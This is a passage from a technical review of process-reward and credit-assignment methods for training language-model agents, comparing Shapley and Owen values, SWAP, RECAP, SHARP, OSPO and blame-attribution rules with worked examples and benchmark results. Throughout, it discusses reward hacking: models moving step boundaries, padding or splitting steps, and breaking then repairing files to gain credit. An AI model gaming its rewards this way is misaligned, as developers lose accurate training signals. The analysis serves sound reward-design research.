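One way to stop padding is to pay only for progress beyond the best earlier point. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how likely the model finds the correct answer after each step. If $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability per token of that answer after step $k$, the step earns

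$$\Delta_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Bigr)$$

These rewards add up to the highest $\ell_k$ minus $\ell_0$, however many steps there are. Rewarding every rise and ignoring every fall would let an agent earn credit by breaking a file and then repairing it. With these rewards, the repair earns nothing until $\ell$ exceeds its previous maximum. Splitting a step can still increase the total if $\ell$ peaks partway through that step.

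The method, SWAP, also penalizes correct answers longer than the median correct answer to the same problem, and places most of the penalty on steps that made little progress. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it cut the average length on six benchmarks from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens while accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. But SWAP subtracts the average step reward before summing, so the number of steps affects the total again. It also needs the text of the correct answer. A bug usually has many correct fixes, so a coding agent would need estimated success rates instead, which require reruns or a critic.

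Redundancy-aware credit for a step depends on which later steps used it. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, in which a language model labels the links between steps as support, context or restatement. The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1. Each step passes its responsibility back to the steps it depends on, in proportion to the weights of the links, and restatement links have weight zero. Because a step can pass back only what it has, listing more dependencies creates no extra credit.

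If the edit depends on the read and the read depends on the search, all three steps have a responsibility of 1. Splitting the edit into two steps, with the second dependent on the first, leaves every step at 1. RECAP then adjusts these responsibilities by how much each step raised the likelihood of the correct answer, and multiplies the trajectory's advantage by the result.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RECAP used 8% to 31% fewer tokens than GRPO and was 2.0 to 3.7 points more accurate on four maths benchmarks. Only about 5.5% of its steps led nowhere, compared with 20% to 25% under GRPO. Shuffling the responsibilities among the steps kept answers short but lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 79.1%, which is good evidence that the links themselves matter. On a second model, RECAP was more accurate than GRPO but produced slightly longer answers.

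This approach requires a language model to label every training attempt, more than 100,000 in this experiment. If the model mistakenly links a later step to a restatement instead of the original, the restatement gets the credit. Because the weights depend on later steps, they can in principle reverse an update, as in the earlier example with the search and the read.

A third approach learns which step was the weakest link. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a process reward model from final answers alone. It predicts a probability $p_t$ that the reasoning up to step $t$ contains an error, and training compares a pooled prediction with the outcome:

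$$\hat{p} = \sum_t \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}\, p_t$$

A very small $\alpha$ makes this the maximum, and a large one makes it the average. The plain maximum failed because the model learned to judge only the finished answer and gave all earlier points the same trivial score. With $\alpha = 1$, the method averaged an F1 score of 40.2 at finding first errors, against 38.1 for the next best method that also learns from outcomes. When it chose among sampled answers, its average accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 54.2%.

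At $\alpha = 1$, though, padding can hide a mistake. The pooled probability is 0.58 when two correct steps precede one certain error, but 0.23 when nine do. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 would keep it at 0.94 in the nine-step case, but the best setting varied with the model and data, and finding it required examples with labelled errors. Jia and colleagues have not used the model in reinforcement learning, where an agent could pad its steps to hide errors. Agents also recover from mistakes more often than the weakest-link idea implies; for example, one failed search rarely ruins a bug fix.

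### Who sets the boundaries

Each of these methods requires a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Jia and colleagues split the text at blank lines, and Nie and colleagues split it into sentences. A parser applies these rules, but the model can still move the boundaries by changing its line breaks or punctuation. Training will exploit this, as shown by the model that put its whole answer into one step. SWAP's boundaries are harder to manipulate because each step covers a roughly fixed number of tokens and ends at the next line break, but they may fall in the middle of a thought.

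Tool calls give firmer boundaries, because an agent cannot create one by inserting a line break. But it can still make two edits where one would do. A developer could reduce the incentive to do this by treating consecutive edits to the same file as one step unless the agent read something or ran a test between them. Boundaries taken from the agent's own plan are the easiest to manipulate, so they suit diagnosis better than training.

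Secure boundaries can still be bad. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, applied the Owen value to image classifiers with different groupings of pixels. A rectangular grid cut across objects and gave coarse, misplaced explanations. Groups based on colour and distance sometimes split an object or joined unrelated regions. The clearest explanations came from starting with detected edges and merging neighbouring regions that the classifier responded to similarly.

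This comparison of groupings relies on example heatmaps. Its result agrees with Rashid and colleagues' experiments on image trees, which also favoured groups that follow the content. O-Shap overlapped better with the true objects than ordinary SHAP did (0.34 against 0.28), but did worse on a test with bounding boxes (0.47 against 0.61).

O-Shap's theory calls for more caution. It replaces the null-player axiom with a "group dummy" axiom, under which every member of a group gets zero if adding the whole group never changes the worth. Owen's axiom concerns single players, and the Owen value violates the group version. Suppose one call in a subgoal makes a test pass, another makes a different test fail, and the score is the number of tests passed. The subgoal as a whole adds nothing to the score, but the Owen value gives the first call +1 and the second −1. A developer who applied the group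 axiom would give both calls zero and miss the one that broke a test.

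## Which properties agent process rewards should have

A property is worth requiring of an agent's process reward only if training, selection or diagnosis goes worse without it. Fairness alone is not a sufficient reason, because economists proposed most of these axioms for partners, voters and firms, who, unlike tool calls, can object to an unfair division.

### What step labels measure

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for all 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. Five models produced the runs on 200 tasks ranging from web research to customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

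Two annotators labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.767. They could see labels from three language models, which may have influenced them slightly. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing those labels and matched the original annotations on 84.1% of steps.

Fan and colleagues also tested 20 models as judges. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the labels and got the position of the first error right in 65.8% of runs. On the same measures, GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 71.0% and 57.5%, and the weakest model, a small Llama, scored 35.3% and 37.5%. Newer models would probably do better. Neutral steps were the hardest to judge, and models often labelled them +1.

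The labels measure correctness and apparent usefulness, but not contribution. Under their instructions, judges give an opening greeting +1, although it changes nothing. They must also consider only what the agent knew at the time, yet a false statement may get 0 instead of −1 if nothing later relies on it, which judges can know only in hindsight. Nobody reran a step to see whether the outcome would change. In failed runs on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, 64% of steps were correct. *SPRM* argues that correctness does not determine how much credit a step deserves, and Zhang likewise treats plausibility, predictive value, information gain and causal contribution as four separate quantities.

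Labels that mark whether each step is correct suit a model that warns of mistakes. But if they were added up as rewards, a failed run with ten correct steps would score higher than a successful run with three.

### Conservation and the environment's share

Conservation prevents that, because the total depends only on what the run achieved. But it can seem harsh on a correct step in a failed run. Suppose the search and the read find the faulty line, but the edit is wrong. No subset of the recorded steps passes the tests, so the Shapley and Owen credits are all zero, and the search gets the same credit as a call that does nothing. Making the credits sum to the result minus the starting value fixes this. If the values before the three calls are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 and the result is 0, the search gets 0.3, the read 0 and the edit −0.9.

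A more serious objection is that the agent does not produce the outcome alone. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, describe two people who buy lottery tickets. Their choices are equally good, but only one of them wins. Pan and Schökopf treat the environment's randomness as the actions of an extra player, nature. Without discounting, the outcome is

$$R = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (A_t + B_t)$$

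where $A_t$ is the advantage of the agent's action at step $t$, and $B_t$ is how much better the environment's response was than the average response to that action.

Suppose a search tool returns the right file half the time. The agent's chance of success is 0.9 with the right file and 0.5 without it, so the average after searching is 0.7. If a run starts at 0.6 and the tool returns the right file, the chance rises by 0.3, of which 0.1 comes from the decision to search and 0.2 from luck. Conservation should therefore apply to the agent's steps and the environment together. Leaving the luck in a step's credit does little harm in training, because the luck averages to zero for every action and only adds noise.

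Suppose the agent edits a line without reading the file, a guess that works one time in ten, and gets lucky. The bug was already there, so none of the luck comes from the environment. The decision to guess lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.1, and the text of the edit raises it from 0.1 to 1, so the turn as a whole gets 0.4. Broadcasting 0.4 to every token reinforces the decision to guess along with the correct line. Over many runs the failures correct this, because nine guesses in ten get −0.6 each, which brings the average credit for guessing to −0.5. Someone who studies only the lucky run needs separate credit for the decision and the edit to see that guessing was a bad choice.

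*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* tests credit assignment methods on a task with two branches. The last action determines the reward on one branch, and a coin flip determines it on the other. Only the advantage and the paper's own method gave zero credit to the last action on the coin-flip branch. They differ on the first action, which chooses the branch. A policy that acts at random wins half the time on either branch, so both choices have zero advantage. The paper's method gives more credit for choosing the branch where the last action matters. The advantage is the better guide to what the current policy would achieve, but it doesn't show that one branch has more room for improvement.

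The environment can also have a share of the credit when nothing is random, because an action affects the outcome both by changing the state and by changing what agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects in a simulation where a clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the patient's changed condition. For a coding agent, the same division would separate the damage a bad edit did to the repository from the bad decisions that followed. The method relies on assumptions about hidden randomness that Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge often fail in practice.

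### Steps that were useful but changed nothing

The null-step property keeps agents from earning credit for padding, but it seems to penalize caution. Suppose an edit is right 90% of the time, and the agent runs the tests before finishing. If the tests pass, running them gets zero credit, because the outcome would have been the same without them.

Suppose an agent's edit is right in 90% of runs, and the agent checks it by running tests. When the tests fail, the agent repairs the edit half the time, so checking raises the success rate from 0.90 to 0.95. An experimenter can measure the check's credit in each run by removing it and letting the agent continue. The credit is 0 in the nine runs out of ten where the edit was right and averages 1/2 in the tenth, so the overall average is 0.05, the same as the gain in the success rate. Training can therefore teach the agent to check even though most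 checks get zero credit. A developer who deletes any step that gets zero credit in a single run would remove a useful habit. The experimenter must also let the agent choose its later steps again after removing the check, because if the recorded repair stays in place, the check gets zero credit in the tenth run too.

A failed search can get negative credit even when it rules out an option. Suppose the bug is equally likely to be in any of four files, and the agent has time to open three. It starts with a 3/4 chance of finding the bug. If the first file is clean, two tries remain for three files, so the chance falls to 2/3 and the prefix difference is −1/12. A turn spent restating the task would have left two tries for four files, lowering the chance to 1/2, a difference of −1/4. Separating skill from luck gives the failed search an advantage of 0, because opening a file was the best available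 action, and attributes the −1/12 to bad luck. Fan and colleagues' scheme would probably label both the failed search and the restatement 0, which avoids penalizing exploration but does not distinguish it from wasting a turn.

### Symmetry, additivity and order

Symmetry prevents a method from favouring one of two equivalent calls because of its name or its place in the log. *SPRM* objects that reasoning steps depend on each other in time and are not freely exchangeable. Requiring symmetry only of steps that could have happened in either order, such as two parallel searches, answers this objection and keeps most of the benefit.

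Additivity concerns dividing an outcome, and it matters when a reward has several parts, such as tests passed and a security check. Cheng and colleagues' training runs are not evidence against it, though critics can cite them because taking the minimum of the step scores worked much better than adding them. Those scores were judgements of each step's quality and did not add up to the outcome.

Process rewards should respect the order of steps, so that credit isn't based on runs that could not happen. Under this rule, the last of several necessary steps gets all the credit only if the developer measures worth by deleting steps. With continuation values, the search gets credit as soon as it improves the agent's prospects.

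### Errors, repairs and the number of steps

Suppose an agent breaks a file during a run that would otherwise succeed, then repairs it. Let the rest of the run be one player, worth 1 by itself. Adding only the error lowers the worth to 0, and adding the repair as well restores it to 1. Adding only the repair leaves the worth at 1. Deleting both steps from the full run doesn't change its worth, so their credits should sum to zero.

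| Rule | Rest of the run | Error | Repair | Error and repair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Owen, error and repair in one subgoal | 1 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The Shapley value rewards the agent for making a mistake and repairing it. The Owen value does not, because level agreement makes the credits for the two steps sum to what the pair would get as a single step, which is zero. Prefix differences also cancel, provided the repair restores the earlier value in full. Correctness labels can penalize the agent overall. If three more steps rely on the error before the agent notices it, the labels total −4 for the mistake and those three steps, and +1 for the repair. Fan and colleagues limit the penalty by ending it at the correction. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) warns that treating every later step as invalid unfairly penalizes repairs.

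Credits should agree between levels before the algorithm turns them into updates, because otherwise the choice of level would change what the agent learns. The advantages used in the updates need not add up in the same way. A turn's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so broadcasting the turn's full advantage to every token still produces a valid policy gradient. Broadcasting is imprecise about individual tokens but need not be biased.

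The case for split invariance is that agents control how many steps they take, and models in training have already exploited this. A developer may want fewer steps because they take time and money, but an explicit penalty per token or per call is easier to adjust than one hidden in the credit rule.

### Policy invariance

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which run scores higher. Under policy invariance, such bonuses cannot change which policy is optimal. Bahrpeyma points out that single steps around a loop may still earn positive rewards, but that no policy gains overall by looping.

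The guarantee does not cover learning speed, however. A bad potential can slow learning without limit, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with different estimates of its action values. For such learners, policy-invariant rewards only change the starting point. That can still be valuable on long tasks with rare successes, and a mistaken starting point does not change the goal.

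GRPO can also cancel shaping rewards entirely. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that when training scores a whole response at once, these rewards reduce to a single bonus for the finished response. If the final potential is reset to zero, as invariance requires, that bonus becomes a constant, which GRPO cancels when it compares responses within a group. To be useful, shaping rewards therefore have to be applied to individual steps. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, adds a potential-difference reward but calls this a soundness argument, not a guarantee, partly because GRPO normalizes rewards across the group.

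A potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that covers changing potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* adds that the result requires a specific structure and does not cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

Process rewards can also replace the original reward without changing the optimal policy. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* proves this for its Shapley credits.

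### Blame for a failed run

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) defines total blame as the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. The worth of a set of agents is how much the result would have improved if its members had acted as well as possible while everyone else acted as before. The paper also proposes performance monotonicity, under which an agent that switches to a better policy must not get more blame if the others' policies stay fixed. No rule can satisfy this along with conservation, symmetry and the null-step property.

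A two-step example shows the conflict. The agent has read the wrong file. A precise edit always works after the agent reads the right file and never after it reads the wrong one, while a defensive patch works 20% of the time in either case. In the last two columns, which use the fixed order, blame is the drop in the best achievable success rate.

| Edit chosen | Success rate | Shapley blame, read | Shapley blame, edit | Fixed order, read | Fixed order, edit |
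|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Defensive | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The patch is the best response to a bad situation, but choosing it raises the edit's blame under the Shapley value from 0.1 to 0.4. Training on that blame would teach the agent to make the edit that always fails. The fixed order avoids this by dropping symmetry.

Checking one decision at a time can also miss the cause of a failure. In one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' tests, at least two of four agents had to change their behaviour for the group to succeed. No agent could have fixed the result alone, so a method that changes one agent at a time assigns no blame. The Banzhaf value assigns too much, giving each agent 3/8 of the blame, so the four shares add up to 1.5 times the total.

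They also propose Blackstone consistency, which requires that uncertainty about how the agents behave never increase any agent's blame. One way to satisfy it is to report the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. In their experiments, this method never blamed an agent too much, but it assigned less total blame as uncertainty grew. That trade-off is sensible for diagnosis, because wrongly blaming a tool that works may lead a developer to rewrite it.

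A related problem arises when an agent would have repeated its mistake. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who poisons a glass of water and would have done so a moment later if it were not already poisoned. Saving the victim would require changing two decisions, so an older measure halves the assassin's responsibility. The paper's measures keep it at 1. This is a counterpart to split invariance, since an agent should not get less blame because it would have made further mistakes. If a coding agent deletes a configuration file and would otherwise have deleted it on the next turn, a rerun that changes only the first deletion will still end with the file gone, and the agent will wrongly get no blame.

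### Which properties conflict

| Properties that cannot all hold | Reason | What to give up for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation, symmetry and split invariance | Two halves of a necessary step get more than the whole did | Symmetry between steps in a fixed order |
| Conservation, symmetry, null step and performance monotonicity | The theorem on blame | Symmetry between steps in a fixed order |
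| Conservation, symmetry within and across subgoals, and different credits for redundant and necessary steps | The Owen credits are the same in "all needed" and "either suffices" | Different credits; report redundancy separately |
| Policy invariance and conservation, for the added shaping rewards alone | The added rewards have the same total in successes and failures | Conservation, until the outcome reward is included |

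The first three conflicts involve symmetry, which has the weakest justification for steps that follow one another. Prefix differences avoid the first two conflicts by dropping symmetry, but they still cannot distinguish a redundant step from a useless one.

### Different uses need different properties

For training, policy invariance and split invariance matter most, because an agent will exploit any reward it can increase without doing the task better. Conservation is less important, since shaping rewards preserve the best policy without it.

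Selecting among runs requires scores on a comparable scale, so that 0.7 means the same thing in a run of five steps as in a run of fifty. Policy-invariant shaping rewards are useless for this, because without discounting they add up to the same total for every run from the same start. An estimate of the finished run's chance of success would work. Fan and colleagues showed how step counts distort selection by having five models choose among eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a research benchmark. For all five, choosing the attempt with the highest share of +1 steps worked better than choosing the one with the most +1 steps. But shares are biased too. The agent with the lowest success rate had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it often gave up before it could make more mistakes.

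Step labels did help when the judge first picked the attempts that seemed successful and then used the labels to choose among them. The best judge's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. This is probably a gain of four questions on a 53-question test, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/53. Without the rule that later steps inherit an earlier error, the same judge scored 50.9%. That rule would penalize one mistake many times in training, but in selection it helps identify runs that never recovered.

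To diagnose an agent's behavior, a developer needs a causal contrast, which compares a step with a stated alternative from the same state. Rewards used for this purpose don't have to be policy invariant or share a common scale across tasks. The developer also needs to know whether another step could have done the same job and how uncertain the estimate is.

### A checklist

The last column gives the basis for each item. "Judgement" means the recommendation rests on argument, and no theorem or experiment settles it.

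| Question | Use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method state the alternative action and what happens after the step? | All | Proved: different choices define different credits |
| Does an inserted idle call get about zero credit on average? | All | Judgement |
| Do the credits and the environment's share add up to the change from the starting value? | Diagnosis | Judgement |
| Does cutting a step in two leave all totals unchanged? | Training | Experiments: models exploited rewards that depend on step count |
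| Do the added rewards have the same discounted total for all runs from one start? | Training | Proved: this preserves the optimal policies |
| Are the weights on advantages independent of what happens after the action? | Training | Proved by example: dependent weights can reverse an update |
| Does the same score mean the same chance of success in short and long runs? | Selection | Judgement, with some support from AgentProcessBench |
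| Does the method test whether another step could replace this one? | Diagnosis | Proved: Owen credits alone cannot show it |
| Does blame shrink when the evidence is weak? | Diagnosis | Judgement |

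## Training methods that use Shapley and Owen values

Five recent proposals use the Shapley value or a related value to train language models. SCAR, by Cao and colleagues, and OSPO, from *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, divide the score of a single text among its parts. SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), and the framework in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* divide a team's result among its agents. *SPRM* derives labels for reasoning steps from a network that predicts outcomes. The table shows the result of applying each rule to "all needed", with each tool call treated as one player.

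| Method | Players | Worth of a set | Credit for (search, read, edit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | Tokens, phrases or sentences of an answer | Reward model's score with the other text blanked out | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), if the tree groups the search with the read |
| OSPO | Phrases of a search query | Quality of the search results for those phrases alone | (1/3, 0, 1/3), rescaled to (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| SHARP | Helper agents | Whether the answer is right with one helper masked | (1, 1, 1) |
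| Reward-and-blame framework | Agents in a team | Score when the other agents follow a baseline policy | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| SPRM | Reasoning steps and the question | Success predicted by a trained network | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for an ideal predictor, but training keeps only the signs |

### Dividing a reward model's score

SCAR is a method for training on human preferences, where a reward model normally gives the finished answer one score, $r(x,y)$. The players are tokens in very short answers, grammatical phrases in medium-length ones and sentences in long ones. Cao and colleagues arrange them in a tree and use the SHAP library to compute Owen values as an approximation to Shapley values. Each span's credit goes to its last token, so the reward at token $t$ is

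$$R_t = R_t^{\text{KL}} + \alpha\, c_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x,y)$$

Here $c_t$ is the credit of the span that ends at token $t$, or zero if no span ends there, and $R_t^{\text{KL}}$ is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The experiments used $\alpha = 1$ for summaries and 0.8 for the other tasks.

The definition sets the worth of an empty answer to 0, even if the reward model would score a blank answer differently. This can break the null-step property. If a blank answer would score 2, the first span added gets those 2 points, so under the Shapley value each of $N$ spans receives $2/N$ even if it contributes nothing.

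The table gives average test scores from the reward model, over five random seeds.

| Task | Model trained | Whole reward at the end | Equal split over tokens | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These scores come from the same kind of reward that SCAR optimizes, so comparisons by an outside judge are better evidence of quality. With language models as judges, SCAR's summaries won 61.2% of comparisons with those from ordinary training, and its helpful answers won 56.3%. Against a method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, SCAR won 60.3% and 54.9%. Unlike attention weights, SCAR's credits can be negative, as they were for the words "disturbing to sit through" in a review that was meant to be positive.

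Using phrases instead of tokens as players cut the time for 1,000 training steps on summarization from 48 GPU hours to 7. The rewards were similar, although Cao and colleagues ran the token version only once.

### OSPO's average over contiguous runs

OSPO trains a model to expand a shopper's query before a search engine sees it. It credits phrase $j$ with

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|} \sum_{S \in C_j} \bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

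where $C_j$ contains the sets without $j$ that are contiguous and stay contiguous when $j$ joins. The appendix lists the sets that OSPO evaluates: the empty set, with worth 0, every unbroken run of phrases up to a maximum width, and the full query.

*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* calls the result an Owen value, but the Owen value doesn't require the members of a set to be neighbours. Suppose a task has three steps, all of them necessary. The first step can join the empty set, the second step alone, or the second and third together. It completes the task only in the last case, so it gets 1/3, and by symmetry so does the third step. The middle step can join the empty set or one of its neighbours, but never both, because the first and third steps are not next to each other. It therefore gets 0, and the credits total 2/3. In a text with $N$ necessary segments, the first and last get $1/N$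 each and the others get nothing. The Owen value would give every necessary step positive credit, however the steps were grouped.

OSPO then divides the credits by their sum, which restores the total but not symmetry. Symmetry also fails in "either suffices", where the search gets 0, the read 1/3 and the edit 2/3. The search and the read are interchangeable, but the read gets more credit because it is next to the edit. Idle segments still get zero credit.

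A rule that uses only contiguous runs can still satisfy conservation and treat necessary steps equally. One such rule defines the worth of a set with gaps as the sum of the worths of its unbroken pieces, then takes the ordinary Shapley value. Roger Myerson proposed this approach in 1977 for players who can cooperate only along the links of a network. Each step in "all needed" would get 1/3, with no additional searches. The rule would still treat the search in "either suffices" as idle, because it never tests the search directly with the edit.

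OSPO produced better search results than GRPO, as measured by NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant products appear near the top. On Amazon shopping queries, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.522 with OSPO and 0.418 with GRPO. On fashion queries, the scores were 0.436 and 0.379. With a smaller model on fashion queries, OSPO also scored higher than PPO, an older algorithm that trains a critic (0.422 to 0.403). The extra searches took about 4 milliseconds each and added 5.8% to the time needed to generate the queries.

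The evidence that contiguity matters is weaker than it looks. In a separate test on samples from 100 shopping queries, OSPO scored 0.782 with contiguous sets and 0.113 with sets that had gaps. But the version with gaps sampled at most 16 sets per query, while the contiguous version was allowed 96, so the test changed both the type and the number of sets. Scores also varied a lot between similar settings. A maximum width of 8 gave 0.782 and a width of 12 gave 0.595, although the two widths evaluate almost the same number of sets on fashion queries (39.2 and 40.4 on average), which are rarely longer than 12 phrases.

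A second ablation suggests that the interactions between phrases mattered little. With a maximum width of 1, a phrase's credit is its score as a query by itself. This setting had the highest average score during training on fashion queries, but the eight settings ranged only from 0.686 to 0.691.

The paper also reports that OSPO's credits correlate more strongly with each phrase's solo score than attention weights do (0.289 versus 0.078). Part of OSPO's correlation follows from how it computes credits, because the solo score is one of the numbers it averages.

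### Policy invariance in SCAR and OSPO

Cao and colleagues cite the shaping theorem to show that SCAR preserves the optimal policy. That theorem applies to differences in a potential, and SCAR's credits don't have this form because a span's credit depends on text that comes after it. SCAR still preserves the optimal policy if the credits add up to exactly $r(x,y)$, because every answer then earns the same total reward as before, and every policy has the same expected reward.

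But PPO, which SCAR uses for training, evaluates an action by the rewards that come after it, and later actions can change the Owen credits of earlier ones. In "either suffices", an unnecessary read cuts the search's credit from 1/2 to 1/4, which raises the credit left to earn after the search from 1/2 to 3/4. PPO would therefore reinforce the extra read, even though the total is 1 either way. SCAR's first two tasks limited answers to 24 and 53 tokens, which left little room for such padding.

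OSPO's claim is harder to defend. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* states that the method keeps the guarantees of potential-based shaping, but it defines no potential. It multiplies each response's advantage $\hat{A}$ by a weight:

$$A_t = T \cdot \frac{\phi_t}{\sum_{t'} \phi_{t'}} \cdot \hat{A}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\phi_t$ is the credit passed down to token $t$. The average over the tokens is still $\hat{A}$, which stops long responses from getting weaker updates. It does not stop the weights from reversing an update.

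Suppose a query has two phrases of one token each. The first phrase alone scores 1. Half the time, the model adds a second phrase that has no effect, and the score stays at 1. Otherwise, it adds one that makes the search engine return the wrong products, and the score falls to 0.1. Either second phrase alone scores 0.

| Second phrase | Score | $\hat{A}$ | Credit for (first, second) | OSPO advantage for (first, second) |
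|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Harmful | 0.1 | −1 | (0.55, −0.45) | (−11, 9) |

The harmful phrase has negative credit in a response with a negative advantage, so the product is positive. Training would therefore make the harmful phrase more likely and the useful first phrase less likely. Broadcasting would correctly rank an idle second phrase above a harmful one, giving them advantages of 1 and −1.

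Two variants of OSPO reduce the problem but don't remove it. One caps the advantages at two standard deviations, so the harmful phrase gets 2 instead of 9. The other uses the rank of each credit instead of its size, so both second phrases get 0 and the model learns nothing about the choice. On shopping queries these variants scored 0.495 and 0.485, below the original's 0.522. Cases this extreme are therefore probably uncommon in shopping queries, where most added phrases help at least a little, but an agent's run can easily contain a step that ruins earlier good work.

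### Credit for agents in a team

SHARP is the only one of the five methods that researchers tested on agents using tools. A planner divides a question into subtasks and gives each to a helper that can search the web or run Python. One model plays both roles, with different instructions. The credit of helper $m$ is the loss when its work is masked:

$$c_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value, but it is the deletion rule, whose credits total 3 in "all needed". If the planner splits one helper's job between two necessary helpers, the total rises to 4.

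This rule works better for training than its totals suggest. If the masked run does not depend on what the helper did, its score is the same for all the helper's possible actions, so subtracting that score does not change their ranking, just as subtracting a baseline does not. But the masked run can depend on what the helper did, because the planner may have used the helper's answer when writing a later subtask. SHARP keeps the other agents' interactions in place, so the answer may remain in the masked run and the helper may get too little credit.

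The planner gets a multiple of its helpers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. A planner with one useful helper would therefore lose three quarters of this reward by adding three idle ones, but a harmful helper costs it no more than an idle one does. The final reward for every agent is

$$0.9 \times \text{correct answer} + 0.9 \times \text{marginal credit} + 0.1 \times \text{valid tool use}$$

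The first term is broadcast to the whole team, so an idle helper still gets 0.9 in a successful run. The null-step property therefore holds for the marginal credit but not for the training reward. The broadcast term is still useful because it rewards interchangeable helpers that get nothing under the masking rule.

Two of the paper's examples show how much the credit depends on the scoring of answers. One question asked what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A helper found 92%, and with its work masked the planner guessed 85%, so the helper was useful. Another asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The helper correctly reported that no formal parties existed at the time, and with its work masked the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper classifies this helper as harmful, and training on that credit would discourage an accurate report.

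SHARP trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining several facts. Its average over four benchmarks was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar planner-and-helper method that only broadcasts the outcome. The ablation on MuSiQue gave these results:

| Marginal credit for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00 |
| The planner | 47.60 |
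| The helpers | 48.00 |
| Both | 50.76 |

The test set has only 200 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the first three rows are indistinguishable. Full credit assignment roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained agents used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

After training, 13.0% of helper calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. Masking any one of the remaining 83% or so changed nothing. The paper suggests that many of these calls are redundant or neutral. If two helpers are redundant, a developer may be able to remove either one safely, but not both.

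*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes actual Shapley values for successful runs. To measure a set of agents, it replays the run up to the first turn of an absent agent, then lets the agents in the set write new messages while the others follow a baseline policy. The agents' credits add up to the team's score. A judge then labels each message $s_t$ as +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it furthers its agent's overall contribution, has no bearing on it or works against it. Message $t$ of an agent with credit $\phi$ and $k$ messages gets

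$$r_t = \phi\left(\frac{1}{k} + \lambda\,(s_t - \bar{s})\right), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the agent's average label. The differences from the average cancel, so the messages always add up to the agent's credit, and level agreement holds exactly. If all labels are the same, this is an equal split.

The null-step property holds for agents but not for messages. With $\lambda = 1/2$ and an agent credit of 0.6, an idle message gets 0.15 if its agent also wrote one helpful message and −0.075 if its agent wrote three. An idle message can therefore be rewarded or penalized depending on how many helpful messages its agent wrote.

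The framework treats failed runs differently, because dividing a score of zero gives little information about who made the mistake. It looks for the first message that put the run off track and pairs it with a better alternative for training. An earlier method, OmegaPRM, labels every step after the first error as invalid. If a database agent writes a wrong query, an analyst notices and asks for a new one, and the run still fails, this rule would penalize the analyst for the right response. The framework instead has a second judge label each later message by whether it steers the run back towards success.

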